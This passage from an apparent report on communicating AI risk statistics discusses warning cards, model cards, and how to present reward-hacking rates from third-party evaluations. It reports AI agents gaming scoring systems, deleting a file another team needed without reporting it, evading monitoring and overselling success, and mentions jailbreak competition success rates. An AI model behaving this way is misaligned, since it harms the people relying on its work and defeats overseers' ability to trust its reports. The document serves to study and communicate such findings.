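The evidence is strongest for career officials, but those studied may not be typical. Almost everyone invited at the military colleges took part, while only 13% of the federal employees invited by Toma and Bell did, and 0.7% of the local employees contacted by Spohn and colleagues. People who answer a survey about evidence may be unusually interested in it. Participants also made hypothetical choices alone, without the colleagues, lawyers and budget officers who might catch a mistake in a real decision. The results are enough to justify testing AI risk reports on officials before publishing them, but not to predict precisely how any particular agency will respond.

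Legislators are much harder to draw conclusions about. Only 2.5% of the participants in the experiment by Spohn and colleagues, or about 43 people, held elected office, and some of them may not have been legislators. *How Research Affects Policy* found that elected leaders can respond to research. In its experiment in Brazil, telling mayors about evidence for sending reminder letters to taxpayers made them 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy. But mayors run governments rather than pass laws, and the experiment tested the effect of telling them about the research, not how they read its numbers.

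The closest evidence on AI comes from surveys of elected local officials in the United States, with 524 respondents in 2022 and 504 in 2023 (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*). About 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, to 74% in 2023. The surveys did not compare number formats, so they can't show whether expressing a risk as a percentage or a count of deaths would have changed officials' views.

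None of these experiments focused on legislative staff, although staff often write the briefings that legislators read. A staff member who shortens the MIT survey to one line has to choose which conditions to keep. Researchers could ask staff to summarize the survey and count how many summaries keep the definition, the time window and the warning. They could then give those summaries to legislators and ask them to estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, to see whether they recognize that the survey doesn't provide that figure.

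## Model cards and evaluation reports: reader tests and a worked rewrite

Researchers have begun testing how people respond to risk information about AI, but most of their experiments vary the information itself rather than the format of the numbers. The main exception is Hunsicker and colleagues' work on accuracy rates and error rates. Advice on how to write an AI risk number therefore still rests mostly on evidence from health.

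### Warnings lower trust but don't raise confidence

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), Zhou, Tu and colleagues studied how 500 US adults felt about using chatbots for health information. One group of 116 saw only the standard line "AI can make mistakes" under some sample conversations. The other 384 first read cards that each described one risk and gave an example of a bad answer. In one example, a user mentions a partner and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband. Everyone then looked at the same five conversations and answered questions about trust.

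People who had read the cards trusted chatbots less than people who hadn't (2.73 against 3.13 on a five-point scale). They were no more confident about deciding when to use one. The table gives these differences, and those between versions of the cards, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Trust | Confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cards instead of the standard line | −0.45 | −0.14 (could be chance) |
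| Health-specific risks instead of general ones | −0.26 | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| Explanation of why the risks arise, instead of none | −0.21 (borderline) | −0.06 (could be chance) |

Trust may have fallen partly because the experiment made readers pay attention to the cards. Each card stayed on screen for at least five seconds, and readers had to rate its importance, while the other group skipped this stage. The experiment also can't show whether trust fell to the right level, because no professional had checked the chatbot's answers in the sample conversations.

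It also isn't clear that confidence should have risen. Among people who saw only the standard line, those who understood chatbots least reported more trust and confidence, so making them less sure of their own judgment might be an improvement. Zhou and colleagues found that the cards were associated with higher confidence among people who knew more about AI, and lower confidence among people who enjoy analytical thinking less. But they ran 15 exploratory tests. Even if there were no real effects and the tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one significant result. They also measured knowledge of AI with only two questions.

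The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help with a disability or chronic condition. People preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship regardless of what they had read.

### Short cards, labels and privacy estimates

Bogucka and colleagues describe an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which people without technical training found longer model cards harder to understand than a short one. But the short card made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy, so a developer who wants to be trusted has a reason to publish a longer card, even though readers find it harder to understand.

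Labels can also benefit the developer. Zhou and colleagues summarize two earlier studies. One found that "trustworthy AI" labels increased trust and people's intention to use a system. The other found that certificates raised trust before people had tried the system, while making them less vigilant. A label of this kind gives much less information than a risk level, and a reader can't tell from it how often the system fails.

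The closest study of numbers is about privacy. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026) showed 44 Reddit users comic strips about a tool that uses AI to estimate how many people match the personal details in a post. For example, about 170 million women live in the United States, but only around 11 million of them play tennis, and each further detail shrinks the group. The estimate is an inverted metric, since a smaller number means a greater risk of being identified. Participants wrote what they thought the characters would do next. In 79 of 132 stories, the character avoided being identified, but participants also expected people to need help interpreting the number and acting on it.

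Imagined stories can't show which format people read correctly. But they fit the result on confidence, because in both studies people learned about a risk without necessarily learning what to do about it. Zhou and colleagues also cite a review of 127 papers, which found that messages using fear were more effective when they told people how to respond. A card that reports how often a coding agent cheats could therefore tell users to check for themselves that the agent's tests pass.

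Bogucka and colleagues repeat the common advice to write "3 out of 10" instead of "30%" for readers with low numeracy. Evidence from health research is mixed on whether this helps, and nobody has tested it on a model card.

### Rewriting a cheating rate

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own safety tests of AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a "reward hacking" rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A company choosing an AI agent might see only these three percentages.

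Reward hacking needs explaining first. It means satisfying the scoring system without doing the job properly, and includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. "Cheating" is a reasonable short name, but some readers will picture only a faked test score, so an example helps.

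The denominator is easy to get wrong. Gray Swan defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal instead describes Astra as cheating in 0.8% of scenarios, which would be a fifth of one scenario. Averaging gives every scenario equal weight, so the rate can differ from the share of all runs in which the model cheated. If a model cheated in all 5 runs of one scenario and none of the 50 runs of another, its average rate would be 50%, although it cheated in about 9% of runs.

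An average also doesn't show where the cheating happened. A model would score 4% if it always cheated in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. A company could avoid the first problem by not using the agent for that kind of task, but it would have to watch for the second in every task. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so buyers can check which pattern a model shows.

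With a shared denominator, the rates become 8, 41 and 80 per 1,000 runs. Readers in health experiments calculated differences more accurately from rates like these, but the dentists' mistakes suggest that the differences should be stated too. Neon cheated in 39 more runs per 1,000 than Fable and 72 more than Astra. One-in-X chances would be harder to compare and, judging by studies of health and gambling, would make the risks seem larger. Readers given "one incident per 125 runs" would be prone to the averaging errors that people make with miles per gallon.

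A denominator of 1,000 could suggest that Gray Swan ran each model 1,000 times. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of the 25 scenarios five times. If each scenario had exactly five runs, there would be 125 runs in all, and the average would have to be a multiple of 0.8%. But 4.1% isn't a multiple of 0.8%, so some scenarios must have had a different number of runs, and we can't work out the total from these facts.

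A reader can still roughly estimate the uncertainty. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same 4.1% rate as Fable. If that is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. On that basis, the gap between 4.1% and 8.0% could easily be due to chance, while the gap between 0.8% and 8.0% probably isn't. All the models faced the same scenarios, so comparing them scenario by scenario would be more precise. Studies of official statistics suggest that printing the interval would reduce trust only slightly.

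Here is the result with these pieces put together, using the interval for Opus 5.5 as a stand-in for Fable's:

> Gray Swan gave AI agents 25 ordinary tasks and ran each several times. Averaged across the tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 8 of every 1,000 runs (0.8%), Claude Fable 5.2 in 41 (4.1%) and Gemini 4 Neon in 80 (8.0%). Cheating included tampering with the scoring and deleting a file another team needed. The tests were small, so Claude Fable 5.2's true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 78 in every 1,000 runs. The tests don't measure how often these models cheat in everyday use.

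The rewrite is much longer than three percentages, and the experiment on model cards suggests that length has a downside. If a news story has room for only one sentence, it should keep the event and the denominator and say that these are tests. The interval can go in a table.

### Why 8 in 1,000 isn't a rate for everyday use

How often a model cheats depends on how tempting cheating is and what the instructions forbid. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, models cheated or tried to in 33.0% of runs. With the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, they did so in 8.5%. Four models cheated more when told not to. A company's instructions could raise or lower its agents' cheating rate by as much as its choice of model does.

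Changing the monitor can also change a rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to monitor for cheating in its hacking tests. It treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly describes its figures as what its current tool detected rather than "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them, and severe cases of overselling success in another 2% or so. Although these figures are lower than Gray Swan's 8.0%, they don't show that agents behave better at work than in tests, because they count only severe cases of two behaviors in coding, and the sessions didn't all use the three models in the rewrite.

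A third percentage is less comparable than the first two, though it looks more so. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects unverified complaints that users have posted online about AI agents. Of 3,607 reports, 217, or 6.0%, involve reward hacking. This is a share of misbehavior reports, so it would rise if people stopped complaining about other problems, and it doesn't measure how often agents cheat.

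### Two true versions of the same data

A press officer could describe Gray Swan's three results in either of these ways:

> Leading AI agents played fair in at least 92% of test runs, and the best of them did so 99.2% of the time.

> Google's AI agent cheated in about 1 in 12 test runs, ten times as often as OpenAI's. Anthropic's cheated five times as often.

Both versions are accurate. In the reassuring version, Google's 92.0% and OpenAI's 99.2% look close because the rates of honest runs differ by only about 8% in relative terms. The alarming version uses the failure rates, states one as a one-in-X chance and compares the two as a ratio. Experiments on patients suggest that each of these choices makes a risk or a difference seem larger, but nobody has tested their combined effect. The tenfold ratio is also uncertain, since Astra's 0.8% probably comes from only a few runs.

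News coverage had already gone further than either. The headline of Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, called the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models "far less likely to cheat" without giving a rate, and the summary beneath it included the question "The end of reward hacking?" A model that cheats in 4.1% of runs would cheat about 41 times in 1,000 similar tasks.

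The Decoder's headline about AISI's tests, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, was correct but left out how often the models tried. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), says the five models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. The highest figure comes from 67 attempts in 475 runs, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 18% if the runs are independent. "Every model tried to cheat" is also more likely to be true when each model is tested in more runs. A model with a true rate of just 1% would have a 99% chance of trying to cheat at least once in 475 runs.

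### Who chooses, and what they gain

Whoever publishes a result usually picks its format, and most public safety data come from developers. OpenAI would benefit from reporting the tenfold ratio, and Google from reporting the 92%. Google could also cite a different test, Gray Swan's on prompt injection, where Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest.

Evaluators have interests too. Gray Swan pays for its public tests and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A company in that position might want to avoid alarming its customers, or to attract new ones with striking results. Neither motive shows that the figures are wrong. Gray Swan publishes its data, so others can calculate other versions of the figures.

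The denominator probably gives report writers the most freedom in presenting a result. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards, and one set of its figures covers 26 models. A report could state these results in three ways.

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 2.8% |
| People who succeeded at least once | 26% |
| Successful attacks | 157,308 |

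A developer would prefer to cite the 2.8%, while a campaigner would prefer the 157,308. The 26% is more useful than either to an official who wants to know whether a determined person could get past the safeguards, though many of the 4,508 participants were presumably more skilled than the average user. The figures combine results from 26 models, so none of them applies to any particular model.

Kouremetis's results can also be reported in two ways. Under ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the hacking tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Passes that involved cheating therefore made up 15.4% of all runs, or 37.1% of passes. Kouremetis leads with the 37.1%, which is the right figure for deciding how far to trust a model's score on the test. The 15.4% is better for estimating how often a model passes by cheating. It is also the figure to compare with NIST's finding,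 on a related set of tests, that 0.3% of all logs involved cheating.

Some distortions benefit nobody, such as Faisal's report that attackers succeeded against an Nvidia model "in 94.3% of 15 attempts". Read literally, that would be about 14 successes in 15. The figure probably means that 94.3% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, which would require a success rate of only about 17% per attempt if the attempts were independent.

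### Fixing the format before the results are known

Developers can guard against slanted reporting by choosing the format before running the test. Suppose model A fails in 10 of 1,000 tasks that take half an hour each, and model B fails in 15 of 1,000 tasks that take two hours each. A has the lower failure rate per task (1.0% against 1.5%), but B has the lower rate per hour (7.5 failures per 1,000 hours against 20). If the developers can choose the format after seeing the results, each can publish a figure that makes its own model look safer.

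A useful rule would fix the definition of the event, the severity cutoff, the denominator and the method for calculating the interval. It would also specify the baseline for comparison, since improving on a bad model is easy. Developers could still publish anything else, but readers would always find the same core measure in the same place.

There are good objections to fixing the format by rule. A denominator can stop making sense as the technology changes. A failure rate per message was natural for chatbots, but an agent may work for hours after one message. A rule set too early could lock in the wrong measure, and companies might train their models to do well on it. A fixed format also doesn't stop a developer from running five tests and reporting only the best result. These problems are manageable if developers register their tests in advance and, when a denominator changes, publish both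 versions for a while so readers can follow the trend.

Current rules require much less than this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks. They may give the estimate in words or numbers, as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another suitable format. One company could report a "moderate" risk and another a 2% chance, and both would comply. The EU's AI Act also requires impact reports for high-risk uses, according to Bogucka and colleagues. Beside the system's name, their card prints the Act's risk level, which classifies the system's use and not the probability of harm.

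California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk partly as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, the law sets a threshold for how bad an event must be, but it doesn't specify how developers should express the chance of such an event.

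Using a single format for every reader would be a mistake because people differ in how well they understand risk numbers and in the decisions they use them for. But printing every format would make the document longer, and readers find long documents harder to understand.

A sensible compromise is to standardize the data and let the presentation vary. Every card would give the number of events, the number of runs and the conditions in a fixed table. Anyone could then convert the counts into a format that suits a particular reader, or check someone else's conversion. A newspaper could still choose the most dramatic version, but a suspicious reader could find the others in a minute or two.

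### An experiment on AI risk formats

Nobody has yet compared the main numerical formats for presenting an AI risk. An experiment could compare them using an imaginary hospital AI system, with two levels of risk and four formats.

| Format | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.02% of sessions | 0.2% of sessions |
| Fixed-denominator rate | 2 in 10,000 sessions | 20 in 10,000 sessions |
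| One-in-X | 1 in 5,000 sessions | 1 in 500 sessions |
| Hours per incident | One failure per 2,500 hours | One failure per 250 hours |

Each participant would see one cell of the table. Everyone would also learn what counts as a failure, that a session lasts 30 minutes, and that the hospital plans 20,000 sessions a year, so that every group has the same information.

Participants would first work out how many failures the hospital should expect in a year, which is 4 at the lower risk and 40 at the higher. They would then rate how worried they were and decide whether the hospital should buy the system if the hospital can accept no more than 10 expected failures a year. The right answer is yes at the lower risk and no at the higher. Next, they would see a second system's risk in the same format and choose the safer system. Finally, they would learn that the figure came from a test with unusually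 difficult cases and say how often the system will fail in ordinary use. The options should include the correct answer, which is that they can't tell.

Comparing worry ratings at two levels of risk would show whether a format helps people tell risks apart or only adds alarm. Hours per incident, where a higher number means a lower risk, might narrow the gap between the two ratings, or reverse it for readers who assume the opposite.

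To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, the study would need about 525 people in each, or 4,200 across all eight groups. Detecting a change of that size in the gap between the two risks would take about 8,400. Smaller samples could easily miss effects of the size found in the AI experiments so far. The researchers should also register their main comparisons in advance, because four formats and five questions would give them many chances to find a difference by luck.

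Recruiting 8,400 officials would be unrealistic. A sample of 1,713, the number of city and county employees in the 2025 experiment, could detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations if it were divided among the four formats at a single level of risk. That would be enough to check whether the largest effects in the public version also appear among officials. A fifth group could read three bare percentages from a real evaluation, and a sixth could read a full rewrite like the one above. Those two groups would have different information, so comparing them would test the rewrite as a whole, not its format.
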